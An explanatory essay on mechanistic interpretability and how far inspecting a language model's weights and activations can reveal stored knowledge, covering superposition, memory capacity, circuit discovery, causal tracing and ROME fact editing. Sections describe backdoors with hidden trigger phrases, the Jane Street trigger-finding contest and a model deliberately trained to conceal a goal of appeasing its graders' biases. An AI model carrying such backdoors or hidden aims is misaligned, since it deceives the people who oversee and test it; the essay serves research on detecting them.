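# Inspecting what large language models have stored: how far it is feasible

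## What a language model stores, and what inspecting it would involve

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Everything a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that describe the connections inside an artificial neural network. A large model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random values and give the model snippets of real text to continue. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct next word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, and nobody writes facts into the model directly.

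Anyone who has a model's file can read every parameter, but reading the values alone doesn't explain how the model works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow carry out cognitive tasks. Before releasing a model, a developer would want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Filters can block dangerous answers, but users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), and developers learn about each one only after someone finds it. Amodei argues that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have".

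Researchers who try to look inside language models call their field mechanistic interpretability. How much they can find out depends a good deal on what it means for a model to "have" a piece of knowledge, which can be illustrated with a harmless fact as well as a dangerous one.

### One sentence, from input to prediction

Give a model the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and it will probably continue with "basketball". To get there, the model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers from a fixed table. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, and researchers call this running list (there is one for every token) the residual stream. Inside a layer sit two blocks, attention and feed-forward, usually in that order. If x is the residual stream on entering the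 layer, then

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, stress how useful the plus signs are. Because every block only adds, the final list is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how much each block contributed to the prediction.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, typically thousands per layer, and each neuron has two sets of weights. The first set describes a pattern, and roughly, the better the incoming list matches it, the larger the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies the second set by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. People also use "activation" for any number or list of numbers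 that the model computes while processing a particular text, including the residual stream.

A team at Google DeepMind followed the sentence through Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Counting layers from zero, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". This step is needed because most athletes' surnames alone don't determine their sport. The feed-forward blocks of layers 2 to 6 then turn the joined name into a description of the athlete, from which a simple calculation recovers the sport. Around layer 16, an attention head, one of several parallel attention units in a layer, carries the sport from "Jordan" to the last word, "of". The model scores the final list of numbers at "of" against every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and "basketball"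 gets the highest one.

Pythia retrieves the sport when it processes the name, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. When the team gave it only names, they could still read the sports from its activations with a small loss of accuracy. Models retrieve many other associations too. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took the residual stream at the last token of a subject's name and translated it into the vocabulary words it most resembled. For the footballer Joe Montana, in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Across many subjects, close to half of the top fifty words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Activations can therefore reveal associations that the model's answer doesn't include.

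This account simplifies how models recall facts. Google DeepMind included only athletes for whom Pythia assigned more than 50% probability to the right sport. In about 70% of predictions, Geva and colleagues saw attention heads extract the answer in the way described. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that factual recall uses several independent mechanisms, each pushing towards the correct answer, and that their combined effect produces it.

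A residual stream of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that stands for one concept. If "plays basketball" is a feature, the point for Michael Jordan lies far along that direction and the point for the baseball player Babe Ruth does not. A feature may match a single neuron but doesn't have to, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting directions overlap (the superposition hypothesis). How much this matters in practice is unsettled. Many researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to pick features out of the activations, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions in terms of a model's own feed-forward neurons can be just as sparse.

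### Dormant and active knowledge

Pythia's weights always hold the sports of all 1,500 athletes. While the model processes the sentence about Jordan, his sport appears in the activations, but Babe Ruth's probably does not. "Stored" can mean either condition. Knowledge is dormant when it is in the weights but nothing in the current text triggers its use, and active when the model is computing with it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information and weights as reading, transforming and writing it. A given text uses only part of the weights. For instance, if a neuron's activation is zero, what it would have written does not affect the answer.

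Most inspection tools read activations, so someone must first choose a text and run the model on it. *Weight Oracles* (2026) calls such methods "fundamentally reactive" because they describe what a model computes on a given input and cannot detect hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to try. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about ranking neurons or features by how strongly they respond. If the test texts don't elicit a behaviour, the components behind it "remain dormant" and the ranking misses them.

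How serious this problem is depends on what the inspector is looking for. An inspector who wants to know what a model has stored about nerve agents can feed it texts that mention them, and the experiments with bare names suggest that a mention may be enough to retrieve a good deal of it. Content that nobody thinks to mention is harder to find, and backdoors are the extreme case. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how an attacker can train a conditional instruction into the weights, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears and then does what the attacker chose.

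In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest in which the public tried to find the triggers for backdoors it had trained into three models. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, participants had the complete weights, 671 billion parameters per model, and could also record activations. The contest also included a small warm-up model, whose trigger was the first fifteen digits of pi. By the organiser's count, which another contestant relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. Full access to the weights did not ensure that contestants could find what was stored in them, although the puzzles were designed to be hard and most contestants were presumably working in their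 spare time.

Some researchers try to read the weights directly instead of going through text. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model. Results so far are limited. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that weights-only methods mostly classify a model as clean or tampered with and do not recover what the tampering was. One such method scored 1.00 on models of 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The paper's own method needs clean models fine-tuned from the same base for comparison, and an inspector may not have any.

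A more ambitious approach is to break the weights themselves into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple pieces. They train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one text, and so that switching off the others leaves the output intact, even when an adversary chooses which of those to switch off to do the most damage. The pieces were often interpretable, and the researchers could use them to edit the model by hand. But the model had four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of the Jane Street models. Cao and colleagues have worked on a model as large as 8 billion parameters, one matrix at a time. They also applied the earlier method to a matrix from a 2-billion-parameter model and used a language model to judge whether the resulting pieces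 could be told apart. The judge did no better than chance (0.20 on an odd-one-out test with five options), compared with 0.62 for pieces from their own method.

Even these methods need text. A matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, and, as Cao and colleagues point out, the weights alone do not determine which split matches the mechanisms the model uses. They choose a split by running the model on two billion tokens, so this approach, too, could easily miss a mechanism that nothing in that text activates.

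### What an inspector might be looking for

The most obvious targets are dangerous facts, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent or a working method of attacking a water plant's control system. Such a fact has the same form as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. Biased associations are vaguer. A model may lean towards "she" after "the nurse said that", or guess an athlete's sport from the apparent national origin of the surname. Few people would mind the guess about sport, but the same bias in a mortgage assessment would matter a great deal. Hidden aims differ from both because an aim is a disposition to act and may involve no suspicious facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) draws on an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude to pursue a concealed goal of appealing to the known biases of the automatic graders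 used in training. The model did not readily disclose the goal when asked, but interpretability tools revealed features connected with it.

A text search of a model's weight file will not find stored facts, because the file contains numbers. The list of tokens that comes with it is only a dictionary, so finding "sarin" there doesn't show what information about sarin the model can produce. Looking up Michael Jordan's sport takes five layers of feed-forward blocks, which are also used for every other name. Some answers may not be stored as a unit at all. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is, the model combined two separate facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could put together a dangerous procedure in the same way, from steps that are each in a chemistry textbook.

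Better tools would not settle which stored facts are harmful, because a harmful fact very often has legitimate uses too. The fact that mixing bleach and ammonia gives off a poisonous gas is both a warning on a cleaning product and an instruction for making the gas. Pharmacists need to know the lethal dose of a medicine, and network administrators need to know how an attack works. The weights hold the same fact whoever asks for it, and they do not record who is asking or why. Bias raises a similar problem, since a model's lean may reflect a true statistic (most nurses are women) and still be wrong to apply to a particular person. An inspection could at best show that a model holds something, and somebody would still have to judge whether it should.

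### Ways of looking, and how to judge them

The easiest approach is a black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Testers ask questions, vary the wording and try to provoke the bad behaviour, but they can miss anything their questions do not cover. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that standard test sets may never include a backdoor's trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass. Deception is even harder to test for, and Amodei compares testing for it from outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The reply can be informative, but it is not reliable.

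A white-box tool reads or changes the model's weights or activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. One takes the network apart and then works out what the parts do, and the other starts from a concept and looks for it in the network. White-box tools sometimes help where prompting fails. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how a contestant cracked some of the models with white-box methods after an approach based on prompts and activations had failed.

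A probe is a simple classifier that detects one named property in a model's activations. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but Google DeepMind instead built one for sport from the weights of an attention head in layer 16. It identified the correct sport about 90% of the time by layer 6. A probe can only detect the property it was built for. Sharkey and colleagues also caution that probes detect correlation, so the information may be present in the activations without the model using it.

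Researchers intervene in a model's computation to test whether it uses the information it stores. Ablation means switching off a neuron, a feature or some other component and watching what changes. Geva and colleagues stopped information passing directly from the subject's name to the last word of a sentence in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. If nothing changes, the component may still have mattered, because other components sometimes change their behaviour and take over from the missing one, as Quanta Magazine reports. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the Dallas example, the researchers replaced the Texas concepts with California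 ones and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is decent evidence that the model was using the intermediate step.

How useful a method is to an inspector depends partly on its coverage, its correctness and the effort it takes. Coverage is how much of the model the method reaches. Amodei reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Correctness is whether a reading reflects what the model is doing or is produced by the tool. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the mechanisms in its tracing work might be artefacts of the method. The same work took a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

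People often skip the question of what a white-box tool finds that a black-box test would not. Anthropic acknowledged that other methods can analyse the problems it studied, and often have. A fair comparison gives two investigators the same model and the same amount of time, one with the tool and the other with only prompts. It also needs a case where somebody already knows the right answer.

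## Theory: how much is stored and whether it can be read in principle

Nobody can count the facts in the web text that a commercial model learns from. To measure how much a model can store, researchers therefore train small models on invented data, whose information content they can calculate exactly in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, and ten bits distinguish among 1,024.

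### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to ten million people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender at random and wrote short biographies from stock sentences. The possible combinations come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The researchers showed each fact to a model 1,000 times and then measured the probability it gave to the right answers. There were 263 possible employers, so a model that has stored nothing about someone's employer is about 8 bits short of the answer. If it gives the right employer a probability of 50%, it is 1 bit short and must have stored the other 7. Adding up the stored bits over all names and facts and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity. For models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best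 results were consistently at or above 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data. Each training sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model can only do well by memorising. The researchers measured memorisation by calculating how many bits a trained model would save in compressing the data. For each model, they enlarged the dataset until the saving stopped growing. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and averaged 3.51 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised this only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits store no additional data.

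Allen-Zhu and Li measured the lower figure, 2 bits per parameter, on models trained with 16-bit numbers. They then rounded the parameters to fewer digits, which made almost no difference at 8 bits and cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter at 4 bits. Morris and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the figure as an estimate made "via quantization", the term for this rounding. The difference in data probably explains more of the gap between the two figures. Morris and colleagues used random sequences, which are repeated in identical form and counted in full. The biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used vary in wording, and the model has to use some parameters to store stock sentences, which they leave out of the count.

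Repetition also matters. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the biography models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, whereas a dataset just large enough to fill one of Morris's bigger models was repeated more than 50,000 times. But repetition can't be the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 40,000 exposures, tuned the training carefully, and still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, though they used a stricter standard that required the model to get every fact right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels in another family of small models. The constant depends on the set-up, and an inspector should probably not rely on anything more precise than "between 1 and 4" bits per parameter.

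In one of Basareh's results, the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it keeps per token. This seems to contradict all of the above, but the result leaves out the table that holds a list for every token in the vocabulary. That table grew with the number of invented entities and held 99% of all parameters in the largest test.

The amount stored also increases with size in models that people use. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning.

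At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes. The total is 31.5 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter and 7 gigabytes at 0.8. The 2-bit figure is enough for 1.4 billion facts of 100 bits each, and checking one fact per second without a break would take 44 years. A real model will hold fewer facts because the same parameters must also carry grammar and skills, and because training data are messy. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk into one part of useful text, with 100 exposures per useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

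The material that worries an inspector may take up very little of a model's capacity. If a page of instructions takes 5,000 bits, it fits into the capacity of 2,500 parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model has room for 28 million such pages. An inspector can therefore use capacity limits to prove that a model does not contain the whole of a huge database, but not to rule out a single page. Capacity limits also don't narrow down where to look. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward blocks from some models, and with 1,000 exposures the attention blocks stored just as much without them. Pythia's feed-forward blocks may have looked up the athletes' sports, but an inspector cannot assume that all facts are stored there.

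### How concepts share the same space

Most tools search for stored knowledge in the activations, which represent many things in a limited number of dimensions. A residual stream with 4,096 numbers per token has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles.

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 at a right angle. For two random directions in n dimensions, the cosine is a sum of n small products, each about 1/n in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Most of them cancel, and the sum is typically about 1/√n. For n = 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.016. The chance that a random pair overlaps by more than some tolerance ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, roughly

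N ≈ e^(nε²/4)

directions fit before anyone should expect a pair to break the limit. With a tolerance of 0.1 this gives about 28,000 directions, and with 0.2 it gives 6 × 10¹⁷. Space for concepts is not going to run out.

The cost is interference. Suppose a tool measures feature i by how far the activations extend along its direction wᵢ. If xⱼ is the strength of each feature j, the reading is

xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all other features j.

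The sum is an error. If k other features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, its typical size is √(k/n). In a model with 100,000 features, each active on one token in a thousand, about 100 are active at any moment and the error is 0.16, which is tolerable against a signal of 1. If each feature were active on one token in ten, 10,000 would be active and the error would be about 1.6, larger than the signal. So superposition works only if features are sparse, that is, absent most of the time. Many concepts in language are sparse. For example, most tokens have nothing to do with Michael Jordan.

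Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks find this arrangement by themselves. They trained a network to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. If the network can only add and multiply, its error behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, Wᵢ is its direction, and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing a feature shrinks the first sum, and letting it overlap with others increases the second. Such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. The result changes when the network sets negative outputs to zero, as many real ones do. It can then store two features in a single number, one as positive and the other as negative, and goes wrong only when both are present. If each is present 1% of the time, independently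 of the other, that happens once in 10,000 cases. With two numbers and five features, the network kept only the two most important when all were usually present. When each was absent 90% of the time it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the best-known examples from real networks. If superposition is common, though, an inspector's job is harder than the model's, because the model can ignore weak signals while an inspector may be looking for one. With an error of 0.16, about 70 of the 100,000 features would measure above half strength on any given token despite being absent. The true number could be much lower, because a trained network might arrange its directions better than chance and a good tool does more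 than measure one direction at a time.

### More than one explanation can fit

Elhage and colleagues also point out that if too many features are active, several different combinations could have produced the same activations. Statisticians call such features not identifiable, meaning that even complete data would not single out one answer. Every language model contains a simple case of this. If we multiply each token's starting list of numbers by an invertible matrix and change the weights applied to the list to undo the multiplication, the numbers change but the model behaves exactly as before. A single number in that list therefore has no meaning that an inspector could look up.

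The same problem affects circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an earlier study of networks so small that researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error and several interpretations of a single circuit, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The paper's own experiments suggest that the problem persists in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so circuits for facts that a model gives with high confidence may be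 somewhat easier to identify. But two standard ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and giving them values from another input, produced completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

Having several circuits might not matter if they are just different descriptions of one mechanism, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leans towards that view. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different but equally defensible choices of analysis could not stand in for one another. The answer also depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole blocks were much the same from one example to the next, but also much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. Switching from circuits to the features of sparse autoencoders does not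 remove the ambiguity, since *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that those features are not a unique way of dividing up the activations either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) regards identifiability as critical to understanding the field's false discoveries, which include plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

To show that a model holds a nerve-agent recipe, an inspector needs to find only one route that produces it, so most of this ambiguity doesn't matter. It does matter when someone blocks that route and declares the model safe, because another may still work.

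### How hard the search is

Even where a best circuit exists, finding it can take too long. A network of just 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons, far too many to try one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out which questions an algorithm could probably answer without trying every subset. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks of the kind that language models use as feed-forward blocks.

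One problem is to find a circuit below a given size that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for one particular input. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on all inputs. Keeping the network shallow does not help, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest.

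Other questions are easy. Given one set of inputs that involve a concept and another set that do not, a program can find the neurons that respond strongly to everything in the first set and to nothing in the second. It only has to run the inputs and check each neuron in turn. Adolfi and colleagues also describe an efficient way to find a circuit that works for one input and contains at least one neuron it can't work without, though the circuit may include many unnecessary neurons.

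These are worst-case results, so although no efficient method is likely to work on every network, the networks that training produces could be easier to inspect. Programs already solve many large instances of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for single-input questions. They doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, given how often existing search methods disagree or return circuits that do not match the model. I would not judge whether inspection is feasible from these theorems alone, but they make a general procedure for certifying behaviour on all inputs look unlikely.

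### Why finding something is easier than ruling it out

The results so far support an argument that inspection can show the presence of harmful content much more easily than its absence:

1. To show that a model holds a harmful procedure, an inspector needs one text that brings it out and an expert to confirm that the procedure works.
2. To show that it holds none, the inspector needs a claim about every text that anyone could enter.
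3. Nobody can try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens.
4. There is probably no efficient general method that covers all inputs without trying them.
5. The inspector must therefore rely on a sample of texts or a partial description of the model, and harmful content may lie in whatever these leave out.

Showing that something is present in a model can be hard in practice, as it was in the Jane Street contest. But a contestant who found a trigger could enter it and watch the model misbehave, and the same test would expose a false alarm from a noisy feature. There is no comparable test for showing that something is absent.

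Even if a tool accounted for 99% of the 140 billion bits in the example above, the remaining 1% could hold 280,000 pages of instructions. A model's refusal to answer a question is also weak evidence that it hasn't stored the answer. Li found that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of factual accuracy in models with heavy safety training.

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that the content is absent, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the tool finds content that is there. Suppose an inspector thinks a model is equally likely to hold a certain procedure or not. If the tool finds such procedures 90% of the time and never gives a false positive, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If it finds them only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%. Inspectors need to measure the detection rate on models whose contents are already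 known, and then argue that the unknown case is similar.

### Whether a narrower claim would be enough

A regulator might not need proof that a model contains nothing harmful, and might be satisfied to learn that it doesn't hold a working synthesis of one particular nerve agent. The inspector would then know what to look for, and could write thousands of texts about it and compare the model's activations on them with those on texts about harmless chemistry. Looking for neurons that respond to a known concept is one of the easy problems. Formal guarantees also exist for narrow claims. *Certified Circuits* (2026) mentions work proving that a given circuit stays faithful to its model when the input changes slightly.

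I think this reply is right for most purposes of inspection, but even on a narrow topic, failing to find something doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored it. The easy problem is to determine whether single neurons separate two sets of texts. If none does, the concept may be spread over many neurons, or the texts may have missed the wording that matters. Small changes to one input also don't cover every way of asking about a nerve agent, which could include other languages, code names and questions about one step at a time. And if the model would assemble the synthesis from separate textbook steps, the inspector has to decide which of them count.

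A model can store a fact and still fail to answer reasonable questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when a model sees each biography in only one wording, it can memorise the text word for word and yet be almost useless at answering questions about the person. Prompting the model with the opening words of the biography might still produce the rest. An inspector looking for one known procedure should therefore try the beginnings of documents that describe it as well as questions about it. The detection rate could be measured in a similar way, by training a copy of the model on invented procedures, some in a single wording and some in many, and counting how many the inspector finds.

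## Experiments that locate and change single facts

A dangerous procedure that a model might store in several wordings is hard to search for. Researchers who study stored knowledge have mostly worked with easier cases, taking facts that fit into one short sentence and that the model gets right, and trying to find which parts of the network produce the answer. They represent each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). If such facts had identifiable locations in the weights, an inspector might be able to read them there.

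### Feed-forward blocks as a memory

Much of this work builds on a proposal in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). A key-value memory compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values that belong to them, in which better matches count for more. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward block does nearly the same calculation. For an incoming list of numbers x, its output is

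Σ φ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ, summed over all neurons i.

Here kᵢ is the set of weights that describes neuron i's pattern, vᵢ is the set it adds to the residual stream, and φ is a simple function whose basic version turns negative numbers into zero. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers per token. GPT-2 XL, an older model used in many of these experiments, has 1,600 numbers per token and therefore 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers.

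The researchers proposed that each key matches a pattern in the text so far and that its value represents the words likely to come next. To test this, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, collected the passages that most strongly activated a sample of its neurons, and asked people what those passages had in common. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron in the sample. Lower-layer neurons tended to respond to surface features, such as a particular last word, and upper-layer neurons to topics. In the upper layers, the word a value favoured most was the actual next word after its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above chance in a vocabulary of more than 200,000 words.

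In at least 68% of cases, though, the top-ranked word in a whole block's output was not the top-ranked word for any single neuron in it. So even if the blocks are memories, a fact might exist only in a combination of neurons. Researchers have still kept trying to interpret individual neurons, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds them almost as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders.

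### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where in the network a particular fact comes from. Their method, causal tracing, puts one prompt through the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting numbers of the tokens in "Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of those numbers, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
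3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a single saved activation, which is the residual stream at one token after one layer. The model then carries on as usual, and the researchers measure how much of the lost probability returns.

They repeat the restored run for every token and every layer. If P is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P* in the corrupted run and P*(h) after restoring activation h, then

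total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL needs 480 restored runs, which is little work for a computer and none for a person.

Averaged over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points. This strong effect so long before the answer was a new finding. Activations at the last token of the prompt in the final layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

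Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of the feed-forward and attention blocks separately. At the end of the subject's name, the feed-forward contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contribution at 1.6. They had to restore about ten neighbouring layers at a time to see these effects, so the method locates a region of the network rather than a single block. In another test, they restored an activation but held the later feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then did almost nothing. Holding the attention blocks in their corrupted state did not have this effect. A clean name in a low layer therefore helps mainly because later feed-forward blocks process it, much as Pythia's blocks turned athletes' names into descriptions that included their sport.

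### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If the middle feed-forward blocks hold facts about a subject, changing the right weights in one of them should change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as the memory. "Key" has a different meaning here and refers to the whole list of 6,400 neuron activations that the block computes for a subject. W turns the key into the value, a list of 1,600 numbers.

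Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps. The researchers generate about 50 short random texts, add "Space Needle" to the end of each, and average the neuron activations at its last token. This gives the key k\*. Next they search for a value v\* that would make the model continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" if the block produced it. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a tower. Finally they replace W with

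W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarises which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the block now produces the Paris value for the Space Needle. For any other key k, the output moves by r(v\* − Wk\*), where

r = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

A subject with r = 0 is unaffected, and one with r = 0.3 gets 30% of the push towards Paris. Among all the changes that produce v\* exactly, this one changes the outputs for the sampled keys least. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The column and row together contain 8,000 numbers, which determine the change to more than 10 million weights.

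On 10,000 factual questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the original wording 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after ROME. After ROME, it also gave the new answer to a paraphrase about 88% of the time, and accuracy on an unrelated fact did not drop. But plain fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6% on the original wording, so a high score there is weak evidence about how the model stores facts. A harder test edited in false statements and checked whether answers changed for subjects that share the original answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The model preferred the correct answer for these neighbours about 78% of the time before editing, 75% after ROME and only 40% after fine-tuning.

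ROME was designed for transformers, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same steps to Mamba, a language model without attention blocks, and inserted facts there too. ROME's direct successor, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. The more recent AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that a sample of other keys does not use. However, within a year of ROME's publication, researchers found problems with using it to locate facts.

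### Tracing and editing point to different places

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layer where tracing shows the strongest effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default because tracing results averaged over many facts point to that layer, but for individual facts the strongest effect is often in another layer. The researchers edited facts at a range of layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

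The researchers found practically no relationship between the tracing results and the success of edits. Some layers were better to edit than others, whatever the fact, and knowing the tracing result barely improved predictions of whether an edit would succeed. Because replacing a fact might be the wrong task to compare with tracing, the researchers also tried others, such as erasing the fact, or training the block to produce the right answer when the subject's name was noisy. Even in the noisy task, which closely imitates the tracing experiment, adding the tracing result to the choice of layer explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

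This can happen because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. An activation after layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it also restores their contributions. Tracing shows where the information passes through, but it may have entered several layers earlier. An edit only has to get "Paris" into the stream before later attention heads retrieve it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If they were right, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not whether the original was stored there.

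People who use ROME today often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action and editing the software's default layer. This is reasonable if the goal is only to change an answer, but changing a model's answer about a nerve agent this way does not show where the model stored the original answer or that it has been removed.

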